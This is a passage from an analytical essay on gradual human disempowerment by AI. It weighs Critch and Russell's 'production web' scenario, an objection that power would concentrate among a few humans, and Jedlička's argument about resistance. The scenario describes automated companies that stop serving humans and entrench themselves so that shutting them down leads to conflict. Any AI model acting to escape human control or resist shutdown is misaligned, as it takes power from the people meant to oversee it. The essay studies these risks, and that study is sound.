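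A united humanity that foresaw the decline could make the same comparison as in the preventive-war example, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, no single party faces that choice. A company that automates its accounts department compares the cost of the software with the cost of the staff. Its effect on humanity's bargaining position is too small to affect its decision, and the same is true for every other company.

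In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, with one category for harms that nobody in particular is accountable for. Their real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. People reversed the damage afterwards, but that might not be possible with more capable systems.

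Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story about a "production web". Companies automate their management because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies then trade mostly with one another, until they no longer need anything from humans. Board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, the companies' facilities are well protected and meet people's basic needs. Humans then have to decide together when and how to shut them down, which in one version leads to military conflict.

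In that ending, the bargaining model could describe only the final crisis, in which humans choose between accepting what the companies leave them and fighting from a weak position. It would not explain how their position became so weak, because that happened through ordinary purchases and contracts.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that gradual disempowerment would concentrate power among a few humans, not take it from all of them. Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. People with money would still decide which films and books were worth making. The leaders of the main AI companies and the most powerful states might number only a few dozen, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The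 essay considers the loss of power by all humans, with alignment solved, about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose, but it depends on the advisers being truthful and on the leaders being able to act on their advice. Competition could make that difficult. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One tells its AI to grow the company as fast as possible, while the other requires its managers to approve major decisions and grows 2 percent a year more slowly as a result. After thirty years, the first company is about 1.8 times as large as the second. The cautious company's managers still have some power, but they lose it if the first company's lead lets it buy or destroy theirs.

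Even if the objection is right, most people would still lose influence, to a small elite rather than to AI systems. But the parties to a later conflict would be different. An elite of a few dozen people who control obedient AI systems would be much closer to a unitary rational actor than the AI population in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise against it, and sometimes reverse it. Their expectations could affect society before the technology arrived, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social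 singularity" for a sudden social upheaval set off by the expectation that very advanced AI is approaching.

Jedlička is right that millions of people are unlikely to lose their jobs and political influence quietly, but their opposition might fail. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. Resistance could also turn a gradual loss of control into a violent conflict. The participants would refuse offers and choose to fight, as the bargaining model assumes, but many would be people fighting other people over who should control AI.
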